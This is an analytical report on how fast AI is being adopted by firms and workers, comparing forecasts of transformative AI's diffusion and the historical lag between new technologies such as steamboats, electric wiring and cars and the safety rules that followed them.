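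One recent figure suggests that the intensity of AI use may now be rising fast. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of American adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The data come from polls by Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, and cover both personal and work use. Their October poll had 2,015 respondents, and with samples of about that size, chance would move such a share by only a percentage point or two.

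The level of daily use is much less certain than the direction of change. The Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) put daily use at 24% in February, three times the Epoch figure for the following month. Pew's respondents described their habits by choosing answers such as "about once a day", and people may overstate how often they use chatbots. Epoch's cut-off also excludes anyone who uses AI on all five working days but not at the weekend. A modest shift from five days a week to six could therefore produce part of the jump.

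The next polls will not settle this directly. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) explains that the October questionnaire replaced "past week" with "past 7 days" and ended the scale at five or more days, so its results cannot extend the six-day series.

### Effects on jobs and productivity

Light use should have small effects, and so far most firms report none. In the study by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said the same of productivity, measured as sales per employee.

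The Census Bureau has asked businesses twice how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok compares the answers:

| | Employment rose | Employment fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

These percentages probably refer to firms that use AI, not to all firms. In the first round, the share reporting some change was already as large as the share of all American firms using AI. If the percentages covered all firms, every firm using AI would have had to hire or fire because of it, which is unlikely. The Next Web reported that in Britain, 4% of businesses that use AI told the ONS it had reduced their headcount.

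*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 66% of the firms using AI used it only to assist with tasks. Job cuts were more likely at firms that had spread AI across more business functions or had invested in changing their operations around it. Once the analysis controlled for both factors, how widely individual workers used AI in their tasks was not significantly associated with job cuts. These findings are correlations, and firms that were going to cut jobs anyway may have been more inclined to invest in AI. The pattern does fit the history of the electric motor, which had its large effects when firms reorganised around it rather than when they bought it.

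National statistics show little effect either. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, found small and mixed effects overall, with some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. American productivity growth had picked up, but mostly too early for generative AI to have caused it. Given the productivity J-curve, the lack of a clear effect proves little on its own. Combined with the figures of 1.5 hours a week and three business functions, though, it suggests that most firms had yet to begin.

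### What firms expected

Businesses have predicted their own adoption well over short periods. At the start of 2025, about 9% told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI within six months, and Allen found that the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. In the longer questionnaire the following winter, firms' answers implied that the rate would reach 22% six months later, between May and July 2026. The six readings from mid-May to late July in the Kent Applied series average 21.1%, about one point below the forecast, and the rate passed 22% in early August, a few weeks later than predicted.

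This record doesn't show how accurate their longer forecasts are. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected 75% of firms to be using AI within three years, up from 69%, which would be slow growth. They also expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over those three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a larger productivity gain, of 2.25%. Employees in the United States expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. A manager knows whether the firm is about to buy an AI subscription, but nine in ten of these executives had seen no effect from AI, so they had little experience on which to base predictions about its effects.

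### How fast is this?

Fitting a logistic curve to each series gives a rough way to compare them. If F is the share that has adopted, ln(F/(1 − F)) rises by a constant amount k each year on this curve, so two readings are enough to estimate k. In the Census series under its second wording, F was 0.173 in mid-November 2025 and 0.246 at the start of October 2026. The logarithm rose from −1.56 to −1.12 in 0.88 years, so k is about 0.50. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% adoption takes 4.39/k, or nearly nine years.

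| Measure | Readings | Implied time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, first Census wording | 3.7% to 10%, September 2023 to September 2025 | 8 years |
| US firms, second Census wording | 17.3% to 24.6%, November 2025 to October 2026 | 9 years |
| US employees, Gallup | 21% to 50%, mid-2023 to February 2026 | 9 years |
| US workers, any use for their job | 31% to 41%, year to November 2025 | 10 years |
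| US workers, daily use for their job | 9% to 12%, year to November 2025 | 14 years |
| UK firms, government survey | 16% to 32%, early 2025 to early 2026 | 5 years |
| US adults, at least six days a week | 8% to 19%, March to August 2026 | 2 years |

Four of the seven fall between eight and ten years, which is much faster than the 15 to 30 years typical of Grübler's samples but slower than a four-year spread. On the Census curve, half of American firms would use AI by early 2029 and 90% by 2033.

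David and Wright's warning about forecasting from curves applies here, because two readings can fit almost any curve. The calculation also assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI. If only half ever do, the second Census series implies about six years instead of nine, because it is already close to the middle of its rise. The bottom row comes from five months of polling, so it may reflect either a sharp acceleration in 2026 or the instability of such estimates. The Census rate did not accelerate in the same way over those months, but it counts firms that use AI at all, so it would not change if a firm's staff went from weekly to daily use.

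For the same reason, nine years for AI is not comparable with the roughly thirty years that electric motors took to spread through American factories. The factory figures measure how much of the work the motors did. The closest measure for AI is the share of working time that involves it, and the executives' 4% is about where electric motors stood in 1899. People may accomplish much more in an hour with a language model than in an hour without one, so the comparison serves as a caution about the figures that show fast adoption, not as a forecast.

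### What hardly anyone measures

All these surveys count firms or people, but rules have to deal with particular uses in particular places. A hospital that adopts AI for billing in 2025 and for triage in 2027 counts as one adopter in the Census data from 2025 on. Adding triage creates the danger to patients but does not change the count.

Sector figures are only a rough guide to how far AI has spread. In the survey for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 27.6% of businesses in health care and social assistance had used AI, according to Kent Applied. The category includes child care as well as medicine. Within it, nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. A clinic that drafts appointment letters with a chatbot also counts the same as one that uses AI to read scans.

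Autonomous use is even harder to find in the data. Technopolis Group reported in 2025 that 85% of British AI adopters used tools for processing or generating text. They used AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, less than any other AI technology, but that was before the much more capable agents of 2026. Two thirds of American users only use AI to assist with tasks. The other third may do more, but the finding doesn't show whether they have automated routine work, such as a newsletter, or something critical, such as a safety check. The British government asked firms about human input and oversight in 2026, but its sample of 3,503 businesses of every kind contains few hospitals, and even fewer railways or power companies.

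Safety-critical AI is also likely to arrive in ways that existing measures miss. A hospital may get it as a new feature in its records system, and a power company as an update to its control software. Ramp's index leaves out AI built into other products, and the person filling in a Census form may not know about it. Adoption figures, whether slow for the whole economy or fast for chatbots, are therefore weak evidence of how common these uses are. A regulator would have to collect different data to find out, such as how many dosing decisions a hospital's software makes in a month and how many a clinician reviews first.

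## Would transformative AI also spread slowly?

The surveys cover tools that most adopters use lightly. A transformative system, able to do most full-time jobs unaided, might spread at a very different speed. People disagree about this mostly because they disagree about what holds AI back today. Better systems should spread fast if the main obstacle is the faults of present systems, but they will face the same obstacles if the main ones are law, habit and the way firms work.

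### Four speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades because of what they call speed limits, one of which is safety in high-stakes uses. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression, and none used transformers, the kind of model behind chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the difficulty of testing complex models for every condition they will meet in use. That may be only part of the reason. If a regression predicts reoffending about as well as a larger model does, a court gains little by switching, and the lag is weak evidence of how courts would treat much better AI.

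Another limit is the gap between capability and reliability. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because nobody could let the cars learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor see a milder version of this problem in tasks such as booking travel, where mistakes do less harm but still too much for an agent to learn by making them.

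Unwritten knowledge slows the spread further, because developers have to learn it sector by sector, and privacy rules can prevent lessons learned at one hospital from being used at another. The last limit is that organisations have to change, as manufacturers did when they redesigned their factories around the electric motor.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this argument holds however fast AI methods improve. In their September 2025 restatement, they wrote that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. The phrase "and should be" makes the thesis partly a recommendation. Where the forecast depends on people choosing to keep a limit, it could fail if they give up that limit after a competitor does.

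*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026) restates the argument. It describes much knowledge work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering a result that somebody answers for. On this account, AI has shrunk the middle layer and left the outer two largely unchanged. Once a firm can delegate a decision to AI, its rivals can too, so its advantage comes to depend on harder decisions. People also have to understand the work to answer for it, which takes time however quickly an AI produced it.

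Narayanan has since added a condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, he called the framework correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). The 2025 version was supposed to hold even if AI improved itself. He still argues that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, but this is a narrower claim than that diffusion will take decades.

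### Cowen's bottlenecks

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects AI to bring change slowly, though he isn't pessimistic about the technology. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) he imagines AI multiplying the number of good ideas for drugs by ten. Unless the Food and Drug Administration also worked faster, few more drugs would be approved. If a drug took three years to discover and nine to test and approve, an AI that made discovery instant would shorten the wait from twelve years to nine, and an even better AI would shorten it no further. Cowen told *The Economist*, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), that the bottleneck could also be energy, data, human stupidity or slow institutions.

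He gives two further reasons. First, sectors whose productivity grows slowly, such as government and heavily subsidised services, tend to take up a larger share of the economy over time. Second, in some kinds of teamwork, the weakest member limits what the whole team can achieve. As AI improves, the weakest member will be a human, and much of the extra intelligence will be wasted.

Cowen guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. He repeated this guess in a talk in May 2026, putting growth at about 2.5% instead of 2%, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). He thinks that compounding would make the world very different within a few decades, but after thirty years an economy growing at 2.5% would be only about 16% larger than one growing at 2%.

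Cowen's argument is weakest in treating the bottlenecks as fixed. The more a bottleneck costs, the more someone will pay to remove it. If human reviewers are holding up a product worth billions, its maker has a strong incentive to automate the reviewing or lobby for a faster process. A firm can also take people off a team if they are its weak members. Cowen's argument explains why a partly automated economy would grow slowly, but not how long it would stay partly automated.

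### Is "diffusion lag" an excuse?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that people blame slow diffusion when the real problem is that AI isn't capable enough. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he calls the diffusion explanation "cope". Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so if AI could do their jobs, companies would be spending trillions on it, but they were spending far less.

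Patel thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks this misses why people are worth employing. A person can learn how a particular laboratory prepares its slides and then learn the next small task, but nobody will build a separate training pipeline for each.

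Patel argues that an AI that could learn this way would be easier to bring into a company than a human. It could read the company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring people is risky because good and bad candidates are hard to tell apart, but a company that liked one copy of an AI could start another. Patel quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy straight away, and says that human-level AI will be able to do whatever they do.

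Byrnes's comparison also suggests the best reply. A skilled immigrant can start writing software within days, but even an excellent surgeon who trained abroad usually has to satisfy a licensing board before operating. Copying can also slow adoption as well as speed it up, because a thousand copies of a flawed AI all have the same flaw. A firm therefore has reason to check an AI for longer than it would check a single accountant.

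The evidence on present systems is mixed. Epoch AI found that no model met its standard on real office tasks, which supports Patel. But Bick and colleagues found that people in nearly the same job differ in whether they use AI at all, which missing capabilities can't easily explain.

If Patel is even partly right, though, the adoption curves of 2023 to 2026 are a poor guide to transformative AI, because they show how fast people took up something that couldn't do their jobs. Two of the four speed limits also look much weaker, because a system that can do most jobs unaided must already be reliable and able to pick up unwritten knowledge roughly as a new employee does. The other two limits, the demand for proof of safety and the time organisations take to change, would remain. Patel's timetable is less dramatic than his argument, since he expects AI of this kind within a decade or two and thinks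 human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years.

### Ways around slow organisations

Even if existing firms reorganise slowly, new firms with no old habits to unlearn might undercut them, take their customers and replace them. American industry electrified partly in this way, through new factories built in the 1920s. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an early version for AI, in which investors buy dental practices or accounting firms and rebuild them around AI, though they say it may turn out to be hype.

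A start-up using transformative AI would still need to win customers from existing firms. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten expects early adopters to supplant their competitors, but slowly, because contracts run for years and switching is risky. Some organisations, such as state agencies, have no competitors to replace them. In the same discussion, a technical lead called the job "pretty much unrecognizable" from 18 months earlier, while someone at a state agency reported that nothing had changed and that the IT staff couldn't keep the existing software up to date. These are only two anecdotes, but they fit the argument that new firms can speed up AI's spread by replacing old ones only if they are free to enter the market.

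AI might also install itself. Companies adopted computers slowly partly because they had to find IT staff, security experts and specialist software. Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that a sufficiently capable AI could do all that work. It could start connecting itself to a company's systems the day after the company signed a contract, and it could also plan how to train the staff.

This takes care of the labour of installation, but people must still give permission. Kling (2026), in *AI links, 6/21/2026*, quotes a case from Phil Le-Brun and Jana Werner. Engineers at a financial company used AI to modernise 100,000 lines of old code in a weekend, which saved three months of manual work. The company's security board then scheduled four months to check the new code by hand, line by line. If the board would have done the same with code written by people, AI cut the job from about seven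 months to four, and a better AI could not have cut it further unless the board let an AI do the audit.

Recursive self-improvement is the most ambitious way around the bottlenecks. If AI takes over AI research, systems could go from ordinary professional ability to far beyond it before most firms have adopted the systems with ordinary ability. Alexander thinks this is the more likely order of events. Once AI is able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, his median estimate is that it will need four more years to clearly surpass the most brilliant people in nine fields out of ten, compared with ten years for the diffusion gap. The AI Futures Project also forecasts a milestone on this path, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone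 moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

The need for legal decisions is a good reason to expect transformative AI to spread slowly, because even a brilliant AI in a laboratory can't approve a drug or rewrite an employment contract. Practical difficulty is a weaker reason, because a system much cleverer than people might find new ways to run a trial or retrain a workforce. The record of earlier technologies can't settle this, since none of them improved itself.

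### What happened in programming

Programming is the best available test because programmers adopted AI early and heavily, need no licence, and leave a detailed record of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared their output.

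They looked at three generations of coding tools: autocomplete that suggests code as a developer types, agents that write and edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. In the table, a commit is a saved bundle of changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to the shared code, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | All three generations |
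|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | about 1,600% |
| Commits | 36% | – | 180% |
| Pull requests | – | 65% | about 150% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The gains are smaller for publishing software than for writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this study as showing that an eightfold rise in lines of code led to 30% more releases, but those figures come from two different columns. The correct pairs support their point at least as well.

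Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort. If the output from below rises by a factor A and the human effort stays the same, the stage's own output rises by a factor

G = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much a stage depends on input from the stage below, and σ measures how easily that input can replace human effort. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 best fit the autocomplete data and give ρ = −3. Even with unlimited code from the stage below, G reaches only 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so the stage above it can grow by at most about 59%.

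The model has five such steps between lines of code and releases. Feeding in autocomplete's 228% gives 9.1% more releases, and feeding in an infinite amount of code gives 9.5%. If the model is roughly right, autocomplete had already captured nearly all the gain from writing code faster, which is a small-scale example of Cowen's argument. But releases rose by 30% with all three generations of tools, about three times that ceiling, so on this model the newer agents must also have done some of the work at the later stages. Demirer and colleagues also conclude that the bottleneck moves up the chain as AI improves, and think the gap between code and finished software may narrow.

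More software has not yet led to more use of software. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. These figures also leave out the software that companies write for themselves, which is where much of the benefit could be.

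A second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 802 developers at a medium-sized company that sells software to other businesses, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on the tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, so the company met its target, but only in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept rising with experience.

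AI probably did not cause all of the doubling. The study's main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a 46% gain at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

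Those who expect slow diffusion can point out that this was about as favourable a setting as exists, with eager managers and unlimited tools, and it still took ten months. The weak result in old code resembles the small gains from electric motors in factories that had not yet been redesigned. Pull requests are also an intermediate product, and the GitHub data suggest that they can increase a lot while finished software increases only a little.

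Those who expect fast diffusion can answer that ten months is very short compared with the decades that motors took. They can also point out that when human review became a bottleneck, with each reviewer soon facing twice as many pull requests, the firm moved much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. More of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although this measure would miss many defects.

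For safety, the change in reviewing matters more than the speed. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that societies can choose to keep people accountable for what AI produces. At this firm, human review was probably only a custom, and within ten months almost a third of changes went without it. Firms can quickly drop a custom like this once it becomes expensive, but a single firm can't so easily drop a limit backed by a licence or by liability.

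### What forecasters expect

Alexander is one of the few people to have put numbers on the speed of diffusion itself. He gives even odds that the diffusion gap will be less than ten years and a 25% chance that it will be less than three. He starts from the personal computer, which was invaluable for most jobs about 20 years before it was used in most of them. He thinks AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such comparisons because a computer was expensive and its buyers may have used it for many more hours than people use AI.

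The gap runs from the arrival of capable AI to the halfway point of its use, so its length is roughly the time an S-shaped curve takes to reach its midpoint. Alexander therefore gives about a one-in-four chance to a spread as quick as the four-year one, which reaches its midpoint at year 3. He puts half his probability on gaps longer than ten years, a range that includes the 20-year spread, with its midpoint at year 15.

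His definition doesn't specify whether AI "does" half of knowledge-work jobs by performing the tasks or by replacing the workers. In programming, AI already performs many of the tasks but has barely begun to replace people. Programmers at some companies no longer write code by hand, yet American employment of software engineers is still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI, according to Federal Reserve research that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

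Other forecasts concern capability or growth and bear on diffusion only indirectly. Two are from the Forecasting Research Institute. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports results from a spring 2026 panel, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* covers a separate survey that included academic economists.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
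| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Alexander | Time from then until AI does half of those jobs | 25% under 3 years, 50% under 10 |
| Institute's panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it comes this century | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Economists | US growth to 2050 | 2.5% a year |
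| Economists | The same, if AI progress is rapid up to 2030 | 3.5% a year |

The economists gave an average 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. In that case they expect the American economy to be 25% larger in 2050 than it otherwise would be. That effect is large by ordinary standards but tiny compared with Alexander's most likely scenario, in which output "goes vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s. The economists evidently expect bottlenecks to limit growth for at least twenty years after AI overtakes people at many tasks. They may be right, but their judgement probably relies on the history whose relevance is in dispute, and "many tasks" falls short of 90% of jobs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also surveyed employees of AI companies. Their median growth forecast, without assuming rapid progress, was 2.5% as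 well.

A reader of Alexander's post multiplied its two 25% figures and got a one-in-sixteen chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs by 2030. This assumes that the two events are independent. If whatever brings capable AI early also makes it spread quickly, the chance is higher.

### Where the two sides agree

Both sides expect delay in medicine, driving and government. Cowen puts government and subsidised services among the slowest adopters, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion wherever errors have severe consequences. Alexander calls regulation a very strong argument for a long gap, and it accounts for almost all of the probability he gives to a gap of more than ten years. The two sides differ on how long such delays last. Alexander notes that regulation has delayed the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor count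 the two decades the technology took to become safe enough.

The main disagreement is over office work that needs no licence, such as software, marketing, customer service and much of consulting. In these sectors, the AI Patel describes, which is better than a human hire, would meet few legal obstacles, new firms could enter freely, and the programming studies suggest that working practices can change within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep making the decisions and taking responsibility for the work. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan said that AI will do any task that somebody can specify precisely, and that people will keep the rest because of unknown unknowns. Even if he is right, AI could be doing most of the work in these sectors within a few years.

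They also disagree about physical work. Patel thinks robotics is mainly a software problem, because people with very little training can already do useful work by operating existing robots remotely. On his view, an AI that learned as people do would largely solve it. The slow development of self-driving cars is a reason to doubt this, although their developers had no such AI to speed up the work.

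AI's record in unlicensed work could also affect how soon licensed sectors adopt it. Alexander expects AI to succeed first in jobs that need no government approval, and that success to persuade regulators in other sectors. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that each sector has to learn for itself, a hospital regulator will learn very little from years of good AI bookkeeping about whether an AI can safely set a dose.

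## How long did safety rules take to follow earlier technologies?

Slow adoption gives regulators time to write safety rules, but they don't always use it. Steamboats carried paying passengers in the United States for 45 years before Congress passed an effective boiler safety law. Americans drove mass-produced cars for 58 years before the federal government began setting general standards for building them safely. Fire insurers, by contrast, wrote rules for electric wiring before the first central power station opened. How quickly rules came depended largely on who paid for the accidents and whether anyone understood what caused them.

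### Steamboats

Robert Fulton started regular steamboat service on the Hudson in 1807. As steamboats spread to the western rivers, their boilers began to burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of about 3,270 deaths nationwide between 1816 and 1848. A Philadelphia panel recommended action as early as 1817, but the state legislature ignored it, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology. Alabama required inspections from 1826 and several other states followed, but each law covered only travel within its own state.

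Part of the trouble was that nobody really knew why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to investigate. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836, the Institute's team ran careful experiments, some of which involved blowing up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and the belief that adding water to a boiler full of very hot steam would burst it. But the Institute printed only 500 copies of the report outside its own journal, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a new study that included long summaries of the old one.

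Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838, but it was badly designed. The Senate passed a bill early that year, and the House acted after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April, killing 151 people. The Act required an inspection every six months but gave no criteria for it. Inspectors' only pay was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they inspected. The Act also made any explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the law on explosions.

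The Steamboat Act of 1852 was much more specific. It created a federal inspection service that tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors could license engineers and pilots, and each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering. The yearly figures in Langlois and colleagues imply that explosions on the western rivers killed 1,191 people in the eight years up to 1852 and 578 in the next eight, although people travelled 72% more miles. For steamboat deaths of all kinds, The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) reports a fall over 30 years from one death per 55,174 people carried to one per 1.7 million.

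John Burke's 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power", the classic account, presents these laws as the remedy for a market failure. Langlois and colleagues disagree. Explosions per mile travelled had already fallen by about 80% between the late 1820s and 1850, as builders improved their methods and fitted better equipment. For example, the "doctor" pump, unlike older pumps, kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat was stopped at a dock.

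To estimate the Act's own effect, Langlois and colleagues extended the earlier trend past 1852. Actual explosions were 77% below the projection in 1853 and 42% below it in 1860. The Act probably reduced explosions, though the gap between the actual and projected numbers was narrowing. The projection comes from a first draft with only 36 years of data, and other changes around 1852 may account for some of the drop.

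### Boilers on land

The 1852 Act did not cover factory boilers. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, gives an insurer's count of 170 American boiler explosions in the previous year, which killed 259 people. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions, while boats and dredges had only 15. The United States had no national rules for building factory boilers until the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a set in 1914. States and cities then wrote those rules into law.

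In Britain, insurers inspected the boilers. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, describes a company whose business was mainly prevention: it charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and only 3 to insure it. In the 1860s about 2 in 10,000 boilers inspected by insurers exploded each year, compared with about 6 in 10,000 for Britain as a whole. Inspection may not explain the whole difference, because careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance. The Hartford company, which had kept the American count, tried the same business in the United States but never attracted enough customers. Between 1882 and 1892 American boilers exploded about four times as often as British ones and nine times as often as German ones.

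### Electric wiring

Cleveland lit its public square with electric lamps in April 1879. Two years later Thomas Edison wrote to New York's fire insurers that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire", in a letter quoted in O'Reilly's *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. But on 19 October 1881, nearly a year before Edison's Pearl Street station opened, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters adopted five rules. Wires had to have a double coat of insulation and 50% more capacity than the lights needed, and arc lamps needed glass globes to catch sparks. Anyone who wanted electric light had to submit a three-foot sample of the wire. A few months later the Edison Electric Light Co complained in a bulletin that fires from arc lights had prejudiced the insurers against all electric light companies.

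One group of insurers reported electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered, according to *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021). Agreeing on one set of rules took much longer than writing the first. Insurers and electric companies drew up a national code in 1890–91, but the body in charge of it never met again, and by 1896 the country had five incompatible codes. In March 1896, 23 people met in New York at the invitation of the National Electric Light Association, a trade group. They sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, and the National Electrical Code came out in 1897.

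The code was not a law, but insurers could refuse to cover a badly wired building, and some cities, such as Pittsburgh, enforced wiring rules by ordinance. At the 1896 National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, William Brophy of Boston complained about men who did cheap, bad work and hid it from insurers and city inspectors. He wanted the law changed so that it applied to them.

Somebody also had to test the electrical equipment. William Merrill, an electrical inspector for Boston's fire insurers, proposed testing products before they went on sale, but his employer turned him down. Then in 1892 insurers considered refusing to cover the Chicago World's Fair, where miles of wire ran close to walls of jute and plaster. They brought Merrill in to inspect it. Insurers and some manufacturers then backed him to start a testing laboratory, according to Underwriters Laboratories' own history,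 *Engineering Progress* (2016). He had $350 of equipment when he signed his first report in March 1894 (Brady, *129 Years*). His staff ran about 1,000 tests in the first five years.

### Cars

Ford launched the Model T in 1908. Yearly figures in the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) add up to about 1.49 million deaths on American roads from then until the end of 1965. Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 45.33 in 1909 to 5.30 in 1965, while states licensed drivers and engineers built better roads, but no general federal standard covered the design of cars during this period.

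The road death rate had stopped improving by the 1960s, and it rose by 6% between 1959 and 1966. In his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, Ralph Nader accused car makers of putting style before safety. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. According to a University of Delaware history of that Congress, the book and a new estimate of deaths and costs fuelled demands for action, which the big car companies at first resisted. Regulators could write the first standards quickly because they borrowed heavily from engineers' existing standards and from rules the government had recently written for the cars it bought.

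The rate then fell by 24% between 1966 and 1973, before the national speed limit of 1974 could have affected it. By 2024 it was 1.19. The federal road safety agency estimates that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, according to the Federal Register (2015). *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) attributes more than half of them to seat belts. The total includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted early or by choice, so it doesn't measure the effect of the law alone.

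### Injuries at work

Factory machinery had been maiming American workers since the 1790s. An injured worker could sue, but had to prove that the employer was negligent. The employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had also been careless, that a fellow employee had caused the accident, or that the danger was a known part of the job. Reformers began to count the casualties in the 1900s. Crystal Eastman's investigation of the Pittsburgh area found 526 deaths at work in one year, and a federal estimate for 1913 put the national total at about 23,000.

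Workers' compensation replaced these suits with fixed payments, regardless of who was at fault. Germany had introduced it in 1884. New York passed a compulsory law in 1910, but the state's highest court struck it down the next year. Wisconsin's 1911 law survived, and more than 40 states had compensation laws by 1920. The economists Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor argue in *A Prelude to the Welfare State* that the laws passed quickly because employers, insurers and workers all expected to gain. Employers, for instance, wanted to avoid unpredictable lawsuits.

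The effect on safety was less clear. Deaths from machinery seem to have fallen where employers now had to pay for accidents they could prevent. But Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose after the change. Miners worked largely unsupervised, so mine owners had little control over how carefully they worked.

### Early aviation

Aviation law came faster. The first scheduled passenger airline opened in Florida in 1914, and twelve years later the Air Commerce Act gave the Department of Commerce power to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes. The American industry had lobbied for regulation because frightened passengers and wary investors were holding it back. European governments acted even sooner. Daily flights between London and Paris began in August 1919, and that October governments signed a convention requiring certificates for aircraft and crews on international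 flights. Diplomats had worked on a draft as early as 1910.

| | Commercial start | First widely effective rule | Gap | Who did much of the work in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboats | 1807 | 1852 | 45 years | Boat builders, Franklin Institute |
| US boilers on land | Early 1800s | 1914 | About a century | Insurers, engineers |
| US electric wiring | 1879 | 1897 | 18 years | Fire insurers, electric companies |
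| US cars | 1908 | 1966 | 58 years | States, road engineers |
| US factory injuries | 1790s | 1911 | About 120 years | Courts, reformers |
| US airlines | 1914 | 1926 | 12 years | Airmail service, aircraft makers |

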